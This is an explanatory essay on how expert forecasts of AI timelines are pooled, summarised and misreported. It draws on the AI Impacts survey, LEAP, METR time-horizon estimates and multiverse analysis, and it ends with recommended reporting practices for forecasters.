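The research group AI Impacts has been asking AI researchers for such forecasts since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 survey's answers from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. Each answer about timing consisted of three pairs of a year and a probability, such as a 10% chance by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2080.

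They turned the answers into one forecast in two steps:

1. They fitted a gamma distribution, a lopsided curve with two parameters, to each person's three pairs. This gives a probability for every year, including years that the person wasn't asked about.
2. They averaged everyone's probabilities for each year.

In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a report for AI Impacts, Adamczewski (2024) repeated the analysis with other statistical choices. Averaging the years themselves did not give a useful summary, because a few enormous answers dominated the mean. Respondents were asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance that machines could do every occupation. The mean answer was 784,000 years and the median was 70.

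### How much the wording mattered

One version of the survey question asked when unaided machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and another asked the same about every *occupation*. An occupation is made up of tasks, so full automation of occupations should come no later than full automation of tasks. But the pooled forecast reached 50% in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations.

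AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods explains that respondents were assigned to question versions at random, so differences between the groups are unlikely to explain the 69-year gap. Grace and colleagues don't know the cause. The occupation version first asked about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have made people more cautious. Only the task version told them to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The first survey, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), also found a gap, with pooled forecasts of 45 years for tasks and 122 years for occupations.

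The answer format also changed the forecasts. Half of the respondents were given probabilities and filled in the years, while the other half were given years and filled in the probabilities. For tasks, the median respondent given probabilities reached a 50% chance after 20 years. Among those given years, the median answer was 30% after 20 years and 50% only after 40. When Grace and colleagues pooled the forecasts, the 50% point was 17 years away with one format and 34 years away with the other. They weighted the two formats equally because nobody knows which is more accurate.

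### How much the analysis mattered

Adamczewski's preferred analysis differs from the original in three ways that affect the numbers. It combines the answers about tasks and occupations with equal weight, takes the median probability for each year instead of the mean, and replaces the gamma distribution with a flexible curve.

| Questions | Curve | Pooling | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
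|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Gamma | Mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Occupations | Gamma | Mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both | Flexible | Median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(The 50% date for occupations is 2110 in Adamczewski's analysis and 2116 in the original paper.)

Replacing the gamma distribution with a flexible curve that passes through all three of a respondent's points hardly changed the pooled result, although the gamma fits badly misrepresented some individuals. A gamma distribution has only two parameters, so it can't pass through three arbitrary points. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted gamma distribution gave 99.98%, which reduced the chance of a later date from one in ten to one in 5,000. The original method penalised errors in probability equally everywhere, so the fit could miss a point near 10% or 90% to match the other two. Most of the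 original fits were acceptable, which may be why the pooled result barely changed.

The choice between the mean and the median had a large effect, mainly on the early and late dates. Adamczewski notes that the original method gives very similar 50% dates when tasks and occupations are analysed separately. Most of the shift from 2047 to 2073 therefore comes from including the occupation question.

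Pooling experts' probabilities with the median instead of the mean can make the group look more certain. Suppose 60% of experts think an event almost certainly won't happen by 2050, and the other 40% think it almost certainly will. The mean probability is about 40%, but the median is close to zero. If 70% think the event will almost certainly have happened by 2150, the mean for that date is about 70% and the median is close to 100%.

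The survey answers on occupations resemble this example. For 2080 and 2100, they cluster near 0% and 100%. A sizeable minority of respondents gave low probabilities even for 2500, so the mean doesn't reach 80% until 2843.

With median pooling, the gap between the 20% and 80% dates in the table is 79 years for tasks and 792 years for occupations, but only 55 years for the two combined. This is odd, because adding a question that people answer very differently should have made the forecast less certain.

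Adamczewski has "very low" confidence that the median is an improvement, and chose it largely for convenience. Adamczewski most firmly recommends showing how much experts disagree. For automation by 2048, the middle half of experts gave probabilities from 1% to 60%. Grace and colleagues had drawn a confidence interval around the mean. That interval is narrow because there were so many respondents, and a casual reader could mistake it for the range of opinion.

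The report also advises against quoting only the 50% year. It suggests saying that experts think full automation is unlikely (20%) to be feasible by 2048 but probably (80%) will be by 2103. It recommends combining the results for tasks and occupations because readers otherwise choose between them. Of seven papers that cited either result, six gave only the earlier date, for tasks, and one gave both. That is a good reason to publish a combined figure, but the 69-year gap between the two results should appear beside it because the gap shows how unstable the opinions are.

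### Averaging probabilities, medians or log odds

An average of probabilities is easy to interpret as the chance you would get by picking an expert at random and believing them. Averaging also ensures that the probabilities of all the scenarios still add up to 100%, which taking medians does not. Suppose three experts divide their probability among slow, moderate and rapid progress, and each gives 60% to a different scenario and 20% to each of the other two. The average for each scenario is a third, so the total is 100%, but the median for each is 20%, so the total is only 60%.

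The drawback of averaging is that differences between very small probabilities barely change the result. In Adamczewski's example, forecasts of 1% and 10% average 5.5%. Lowering the 1% forecast tenfold, to 0.1%, only reduces the average to 5.05%.

Averaging log odds gives that difference more weight. The odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so 20% is odds of 1 to 4. Averaging the logarithms of the odds and converting back to a probability gives 3.2% for the first pair and 1.0% for the second. This makes sense if the doubtful forecaster has strong evidence, because independent pieces of evidence add up in log odds. If that forecaster is just overconfident, the method gives the most weight to the worst answer. A single answer of 0% makes the pooled probability zero, unless someone else says 100%, in which case the result is undefined.

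Many respondents in the AI Impacts survey answered 0% or 100%. An analyst can replace extreme answers with less extreme ones, but then the choice of cutoff largely determines the result. In Adamczewski's informal comparison, averaging probabilities gave about the same result as averaging log odds after raising all answers below 10% to 10% and lowering all answers above 90% to 90%. This correction is severe because the survey explicitly asked for 10% and 90% dates.

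Pooling log odds causes fewer problems when the forecasts are less extreme. Atkinson used log odds to combine fitted distributions from a collection of AGI forecasts and got a 50% chance of AGI by 2043. The results were fairly close to those of the original method.

A few absurdly late dates or overconfident probabilities have little effect on the median. The median also gives the same curve whether an analyst takes the median probability for each year or the median year for each probability, because the median probability has reached 50% by a given year exactly when at least half of the experts have reached 50% by then. But when experts are split into two camps, the median can jump from one camp to the other after a few people change their minds.

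Evidence from other fields doesn't settle which pooling method to use. *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures* (Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2021) tested many methods on three datasets and found that most did better than either the simple average or the median. Many of these methods use information about the forecasters, such as their prior knowledge. But *Combining predictive distributions* points out that analysts need past forecasts with known outcomes to estimate a combination formula. Nobody has a track record of predicting full automation.

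Averaging experts' probabilities is the best default for forecasting when advanced AI will arrive, because the result still reflects the sceptics and the people with very early dates. The median is a useful check. If it differs widely from the average, the experts disagree too much for any single curve to represent them.

No pooling method can remove an error that all the forecasters share. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters (people with excellent records on geopolitical questions), AI experts and the public had all expected AI to improve too slowly. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked how long METR's 80% time horizon would be by the end of the year. The medians were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. Before the survey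 closed in May, METR published a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Claude Mythos. The three medians were close together, and AI had reached or nearly reached all of them with more than seven months of the year left.

### What a panel's median leaves out

That survey was part of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which reports the views of 339 experts (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). For most quantities, each expert gives a median and a 25th and 75th percentile, and the headline forecast is the median of the experts' medians. In 2025, the headline forecast was that AI would assist with 18% of US work hours by 2030.

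The headline figure is a median, so it doesn't show the spread of the forecasts, although the full report does in pooled distributions and percentile charts. Murphy and colleagues estimate that 49% of the total variation in the forecasts comes from each expert's own uncertainty and 51% from disagreement between experts. On some questions, the median describes the panel poorly. For example, a quarter of the experts expected drugs discovered with AI to earn most of the revenue from newly approved US drugs in 2040, and another quarter expected them to earn less than 10%.

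The "median expert" may not match any real expert, because the median is taken separately at each probability. Suppose three experts are asked for the dates by which they see a 25% and a 50% chance. The first says 2030 and 2050, the second 2035 and 2036, and the third 2038 and 2040. The medians are 2035 and 2040, a pair that none of them gave.

LEAP averages the answers to questions about scenarios so that the results add up to 100%. One of these questions shows that wording can change what a number means as well as its size. LEAP asked its members what percentage of them would say in 2030 that progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. The report presented the average answer for rapid progress, 23%, as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But a member who was sure that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid" would also have answered 23%, while seeing no chance of a majority choosing it. According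 to comments on *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute revised both the report and that post after critics, including titotal, pointed this out.

Economic forecasters can limit confusion between different summaries of a forecast by reporting several together. A 2021 European Central Bank release on its survey of professional forecasters gave an average long-term inflation forecast of 1.7%, a median of 1.7% and a pooled distribution with a mean of 1.6%. The choice of summary matters more for AI dates, where the three can be decades apart.

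### How headlines go wrong

The year in the title of *AI 2027* is a mode, the single most likely year in a forecast. When the scenario came out in April 2025, its lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast had already moved to 2028. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explained that the scenario kept 2027 because it was still his most likely year and because changing it would have been annoying. Eli Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that 2027 was at or close to the most likely year for basically everyone on the team.

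In January 2026, several newspapers reported that the AI Futures Project had pushed its forecast back by years. Its *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) replied that the *Guardian*, the *Independent* and others had compared the old mode with a different kind of figure from a new simulation, and had treated a result based on Lifland's assumptions as Kokotajlo's view. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved from 2028 to December 2030. In October, *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) repeated the error, describing the change as a move in Kokotajlo's median from 2027 to 2034.

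Comparing an old mode with a new median creates an apparent delay even if nobody has changed their mind. For the forecaster with a five-year median wait, the mode is late 2028 and the median is the start of 2032, so this delay would be about three years.

The new figure in those articles was the date the simulation gives when every input is set to its own median, so it was not a median either. That date can differ a lot from the median of the simulated dates. Suppose a project has two stages, each equally likely to take 1, 2 or 8 years, independently of the other. With both stages at their median, the project takes 4 years. But five of the nine equally likely combinations take 9 years or more, so the median for the whole project is 9 years.

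Another mistake is to treat the share of forecasters who expect something by a given date as the probability that it will happen by then. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports a median of 2030 for human-level machine intelligence from an earlier survey, which is the median of the individual forecasters' medians. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that 90% of the same group expected it by 2040. That doesn't mean the group gave it a 90% chance of happening by 2040. If 90% of forecasters put the chance at 60% and the rest put it at 20%, the average probability is 56%.

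In the AI Impacts survey, 2047 is the year when the researchers' average probability reaches 50%. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* calls it a "median estimate", which suggests instead that half of the researchers named an earlier year.

Forecasters' own headlines can also leave out uncertainty. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues published an update titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". In the text, they say an AI system able to replace a company's human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35–65%.

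## Testing and reporting robustness

Readers of a forecast usually see the result of one combination of statistical choices, although other combinations may be just as defensible. Social scientists have the same problem, and some now run an analysis in every reasonable way and publish all the results.

### Running every reasonable analysis

A specification is one complete set of choices, from raw data to result. Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues (2016), in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*, pointed out that different choices turn the same raw data into many different datasets, each with its own result. They called the whole collection a multiverse. A year earlier, Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015), in *Specification Curve*, had set out a similar procedure:

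1. List every choice and its reasonable options, and form all the combinations. An option is reasonable if it fits the theory, should be statistically valid and isn't a near-copy of another option.
2. Run all the combinations and plot the results from lowest to highest. Marks under each result show which options produced it.
3. Test whether chance alone could have produced the whole set of results.

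Simonsohn and colleagues tried their method on a 2014 study which found that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people, supposedly because people take fewer precautions. Critics had proposed other analyses in which the effect disappeared. Simonsohn and colleagues identified five choices, such as which storms to exclude, and combined the options into 1,728 specifications. The estimates ranged from one fewer death to 12 more. Most were in the direction the study had predicted, but only 37 of those were statistically significant. For the third step, they shuffled the names among the hurricanes, so that names could have no effect, and ran all 1,728 specifications again on each shuffled dataset.

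For a time-horizon forecast, the list might contain two ways to average human times, two ways to treat failed human attempts, two sets of tasks, four success curves, three start dates and three growth curves. Combining these choices gives 288 specifications. Running them all is manageable, since METR already fits about 300,000 logistic curves to produce its results, mostly for the confidence intervals.

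Running the combinations matters because the effects of two choices don't simply add up or multiply. In the March 2026 note for METR, Barry's estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40% when only private tasks were used, and by 36% when the task lengths were corrected for noise. If the two effects multiplied, making both changes would give a horizon of about 4 hours 35 minutes. Barry got 5 hours 20 minutes, because the noise correction was smaller on the private tasks.

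### Deciding what belongs on the list

Analysts also choose which options to test, and weak options can outnumber good ones. *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse* (Del Giudice and Gangestad, 2021) gives the example of five choices with two options each, or 32 specifications. If one option is clearly better in every case, only one of the 32 specifications (3%) is fully justified. With three options each, the share falls to 0.4%. The median of all the results then mostly reflects poorly justified analyses.

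Del Giudice and Gangestad recommend treating options as interchangeable only when there is good reason to expect them to work equally well. If one option is better, the analyst should use it. METR's old regularization error, for example, doesn't belong in a multiverse because including it would double the number of specifications and make half of them wrong. If nobody knows which option is better, as with the size of the noise correction, the analyst should show both and call the comparison exploratory.

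Options that answer different questions also need separate analyses. The forecast dates for a one-month horizon at 50% success and at 80% success can both be right, so the gap between them doesn't measure uncertainty. Linde, Sun and Chan (2026), in *IPMAN*, describe a dispute of this kind over a study whose 3.6 billion specifications seemed to show that political science findings were fragile. A critic replied that many of the specifications were unjustified, and the results became more stable when most of those were removed.

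Experts may still disagree about the list. In *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman describe how one team ran a specification curve on teenagers' use of digital technology and concluded that any link with well-being was small. Another team doubted some of the choices, ran its own curve on the same data and found a substantial negative link between social media use and girls' well-being. The method couldn't show which team was right. Simonsohn and colleagues say one of its main uses is to show whether two analysts disagree about which methods are valid or have only reported different results from the same set of valid methods.

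### Nine dates for one system

The table is a small version of such an analysis, built from published numbers. It shows how many months Opus 4.6's horizon would take to reach a working month (167 hours) if the doubling time stayed constant. The adjusted horizons are Barry's. METR estimated the doubling times at 3.6 months in November 2026, 4.3 months for systems released since 2023, and 7 months in the original 2025 paper.

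| Horizon of Opus 4.6 | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 4.3 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours (as published) | 14 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 7 hours 38 minutes (adjusted for noise) | 16 months | 19 months | 31 months |
| 7 hours 11 minutes (private tasks only) | 16 months | 20 months | 32 months |

If we count from February 2026, when Anthropic released Opus 4.6, the dates run from April 2027 to October 2028. Most of that range comes from the growth rate, which moves the date by 13 to 16 months. The choice of starting horizon moves it by at most five months.

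This illustration uses an early-2026 system, and developers have released stronger ones since. It treats the horizon and the doubling time as separate choices, but a full analysis would recalculate the doubling time for every row. For example, leaving out the public tasks also slows the trend. The fastest doubling time comes from a newer suite with longer tasks and may not be compatible with any of the three horizons.

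Two more published numbers would widen the range. A starting value of 5 hours 20 minutes, with both of Barry's changes, would raise the longest wait from 32 months to 35. The 89-day doubling time that METR found for systems released since 2024 would lower the shortest wait from 14 months to 11.

The number of cells that agree doesn't measure probability. Six of the nine waits are 20 months or less, but that doesn't make the chance of such a wait two-thirds. Adding a column for METR's estimate since 2019 (196 days, or 6.4 months) would reduce the share to half without any new evidence about AI. Rohrer and colleagues discuss this "illusion of probability" and an alternative reading, in which every result from a justified specification counts as possible, however rarely it occurs. Anyone who wants a probability has to weight each result by how plausible its specification is.

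### What a confidence interval covers

The nine dates also leave out sampling error. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. With a doubling time of 4.3 months, the lower end gives a wait of 21 months and the upper end a wait of 6 months, a much wider range than in the middle column of the table.

Because METR's bootstrap resamples tasks and attempts, the interval shows roughly how much the horizon might change with a new set of tasks of the same kind. It leaves out errors in the task lengths and in the shape of the success curve, and it doesn't cover other kinds of work.

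The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) makes a related distinction between benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy in AI 800-3, its 2026 guide to statistical models for AI evaluation. NIST's *New Report*, which summarises the guide, defines benchmark accuracy as how well an AI system does on the questions in a benchmark, and generalized accuracy as how well it would do on all similar questions. Suppose a system always gets the same 50 of a benchmark's 100 questions right and the other 50 wrong. Its benchmark accuracy is exactly 50%, but its generalized accuracy could be anywhere from about 40% to 60%, because another 100 questions might have been easier or harder. Two systems can therefore differ clearly on a benchmark without enough evidence to show that they differ on similar questions.

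METR's intervals describe the second kind of accuracy, so they are too wide for some comparisons. A task-by-task comparison showed that GPT-4o and o3 did significantly worse after METR changed its testing software, even though their new horizons were within the old intervals.

An interval can also get narrower while an error it doesn't include gets larger. On METR's original suite, the upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times its estimated horizon. On the enlarged suite of January 2026, it was 2.3 times, because METR had added long tasks. But almost all of the added long tasks had estimated lengths, and the interval is calculated as if those lengths were exact.

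The interval for the doubling time has similar limits. For systems released since 2023, it runs from 107 to 161 days. On the same suite, METR estimates a doubling time of 196 days with a 2019 start date and 89 days with a 2024 start date, both outside that interval.

### Comparing specifications on hidden data

An analyst can shorten the list of specifications by testing which ones predict hidden results best. The test needs a proper scoring rule, which gives the best average score to a forecaster who states the true probability.

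Suppose an AI system passes 70% of attempts on some hidden tasks, and one specification predicts 70% while another predicts 100%. One possible score, where lower is better, is the average distance between the prediction and each result (1 for a pass, 0 for a fail). The accurate prediction gets 0.42 and the overconfident one gets 0.30, so this score rewards overconfidence. The Brier score squares the distances, which lowers the accurate prediction's score to 0.21 and leaves the other at 0.30. Both the Brier score and the logarithmic score that METR uses to fit its curves are proper, meaning that predicting the true probability gives the best expected score.

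Nguyen and Fithian also score the horizons directly. For an 80% horizon, they add a penalty of 0.8 points for each failure on a task shorter than the horizon and 0.2 points for each success on a longer one. Tasks that the system passes exactly 80% of the time have an average penalty of 0.16 on either side of the horizon. If the horizon is too long, it includes tasks with a lower success rate, and the failures on them add more to the penalty than the successes would have if the horizon were shorter. If it is too short, it excludes tasks with a higher success rate, and the successes on them add more than the failures would have.

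Every proper scoring rule for pass-or-fail results is a weighted mixture of these threshold scores. Nguyen and Fithian therefore plot the score at every threshold from 0% to 100%, in a chart called a Murphy diagram. A specification that does better at every threshold also does better under any proper rule. Their two new fits did better than the shared-slope logistic curve at almost every threshold above 40%.

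The held-out tasks in these tests all take people 30 hours or less, and the tests involve only existing AI systems. A specification can predict such results very well and still give a bad date for reaching a one-year horizon, because that date depends mostly on future growth.

To test a growth curve, an analyst has to fit it without the later systems and then check how well it predicts them, as Epoch AI did. Its test on METR's time horizons covered a little over two years, enough for about four separate six-month tests but only one two-year test. Overlapping tests provide less evidence than the same number of separate tests because a single speed-up affects all of them. This helps explain why Epoch AI detected a speed-up but couldn't settle on one curve.

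### Checking a forecast against events

In January 2026, Cotra forecast a median horizon of 24 hours for the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40 hours. Seven weeks later, Cotra replaced that forecast with a guess of more than 100 hours.

The measured horizon of Opus 4.6, about 12 hours, was still below the forecast's 20th percentile. Cotra changed the forecast because most of the year was left. Opus 4.6 had also solved, at least some of the time, 14 of the 19 software tasks in METR's suite that take people more than eight hours, although it solved only four reliably.

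Extrapolation mostly supports the change. Starting from 12 hours in early February, a seven-month doubling time gives about 35 hours at the end of the year, and a 4.3-month doubling time gives about 70. But Barry's noise-adjusted horizon with a seven-month doubling time gives about 23 hours, close to the original median. The original forecast therefore looked far too low only if one accepted the published horizon or the faster growth rate.

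The growth rate was probably the main mistake. The forecast relied mainly on the slower long-run trend, and two weeks later METR published the 131-day doubling time for systems released since 2023. From the same five-hour starting point, that rate gives 42 hours, just above Cotra's 80th percentile.

One result above a forecaster's 80th percentile is weak evidence against the forecaster, because this should happen one time in five even if the forecasts are well calibrated. A series of misses in the same direction is stronger evidence. Cotra acknowledged a repeated miss in "I underestimated AI capabilities (again)", and Todd found the same bias toward underestimation among experts, superforecasters and the public.

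Cotra's forecast was also hard to check because almost all of its range was above 16 hours, the limit METR gives for reliable measurement, and because METR's November update used different tasks. Forecasters can reduce this problem by naming the measurement to check the forecast against, and a substitute in case that measurement is discontinued.

### What to report

Several habits would make forecasts easier to check and to reuse:

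1. Define the quantity. A forecast of "month-long tasks" should state the kind of work, the success rate and whether it means a typical task or a random one. In Moss's analysis, *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, that last distinction changes the 80% horizon by roughly a factor of ten.
2. Publish the result of every attempt, by people as well as AI systems. METR's public data made most of the reanalyses possible, but Moss lacked some of the human times and had to treat task lengths as exact. Evaluators can publish results while keeping the tasks themselves private.
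3. Fix the main specification before the new results arrive. Otherwise an analyst can drift towards whichever choices give the expected answer. Simonsohn and colleagues suggest committing to a whole set of specifications, so that the result doesn't depend on one arbitrary choice made early.
4. Report the current horizon and the doubling time separately. A reader who disputes one of them can then replace it and recalculate the date.
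5. Give horizons at two success rates. Noise in the task lengths and failures on easy tasks push the strongest systems' 50% horizons up and their 80% horizons down, so a change in only one of them is a reason to check the fit.
6. Show rival growth curves with the date that each implies. On a chart of past data the curves look almost the same, and the dates show how much depends on the choice.
7. State what the confidence interval leaves out. Readers otherwise tend to assume that it covers everything.
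8. Keep a dated log of corrections, with the old figures. METR's correction of March 2026 lowered some horizons by up to 20%. Someone who compared an uncorrected figure with a later, corrected one could mistake the difference for a slowdown.

METR already does much of this. It publishes its data and code, gives horizons at 50% and 80%, and keeps a dated list of updates. Epoch AI chose its main test in advance, which is a good example of the third habit.

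Existing guidance addresses some of these problems. NIST's summary of AI 800-3 warns that evaluators often rely on unstated assumptions, mix up different kinds of performance or misjudge uncertainty. It recommends that they define what they are measuring and disclose their statistical model. AI 800-3 demonstrates generalized linear mixed models, which estimate the difficulty of each question as well as the ability of each AI system. These models need the results on individual questions, which is another reason to publish them. In one of NIST's examples, AI systems averaged about 83% on each of two sets of questions, but their answers to any given question were much more consistent in one set than in the other, a difference the averages alone would not show.

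A second NIST document, AI 800-2, covers how to run automated benchmarks. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST invited comments on the draft until the end of March 2026. According to *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026), the draft calls for confidence intervals or standard errors, and for suitably qualified claims. Both NIST documents cover the measurement of existing AI systems. Forecasters also need the fourth and sixth habits, because a forecast that starts from a good measurement can still give the wrong date.

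Nguyen and Fithian would add two charts to any published time horizons. One plots each task's difficulty for AI against how long it takes humans. The other shows how the chance of success at several fixed task lengths has changed from one AI system to the next. Both reveal ranges where human time is a poor guide to difficulty, such as the flat stretch between two and 30 minutes. The charts would matter even more outside software. Nguyen and Fithian cite a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues, which found that human time only weakly predicted AI success across a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

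### Whether more numbers confuse readers

One objection to reporting many analyses is that most readers want a single date. Rohrer and colleagues argue that people tend to ignore variation even in a single analysis, and that misreading may become the norm when they are given hundreds of unstructured results. So many analyses can also look so thorough that readers become too confident in them.

Linde and colleagues explain that one of the usual charts, the density plot, shows how often each result occurs but hides the choices behind the results. Another, the specification curve, shows the choices but soon becomes unreadable, because each added choice at least doubles the number of results. Simonsohn and colleagues plotted only the highest and lowest of their 1,728 hurricane estimates and a random 200 of the others. Linde and colleagues propose a decision tree, cut back to the choices that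 change the result most. Similarly, *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), which uses AI agents to run multiverse analyses, marks only the three choices that most often overturn the published finding under each specification curve.

Forecasters can do the same in words by running all the specifications, putting the full results in an appendix, and giving most readers one main date, one range and the choice that affects the date most. For the example above, they might write: "If horizons keep doubling every 4.3 months, they will reach a working month around June 2027. Other reasonable choices give dates from April 2027 to October 2028, mainly because the growth rate is uncertain. These dates don't allow for sampling error or a future change in the growth rate."
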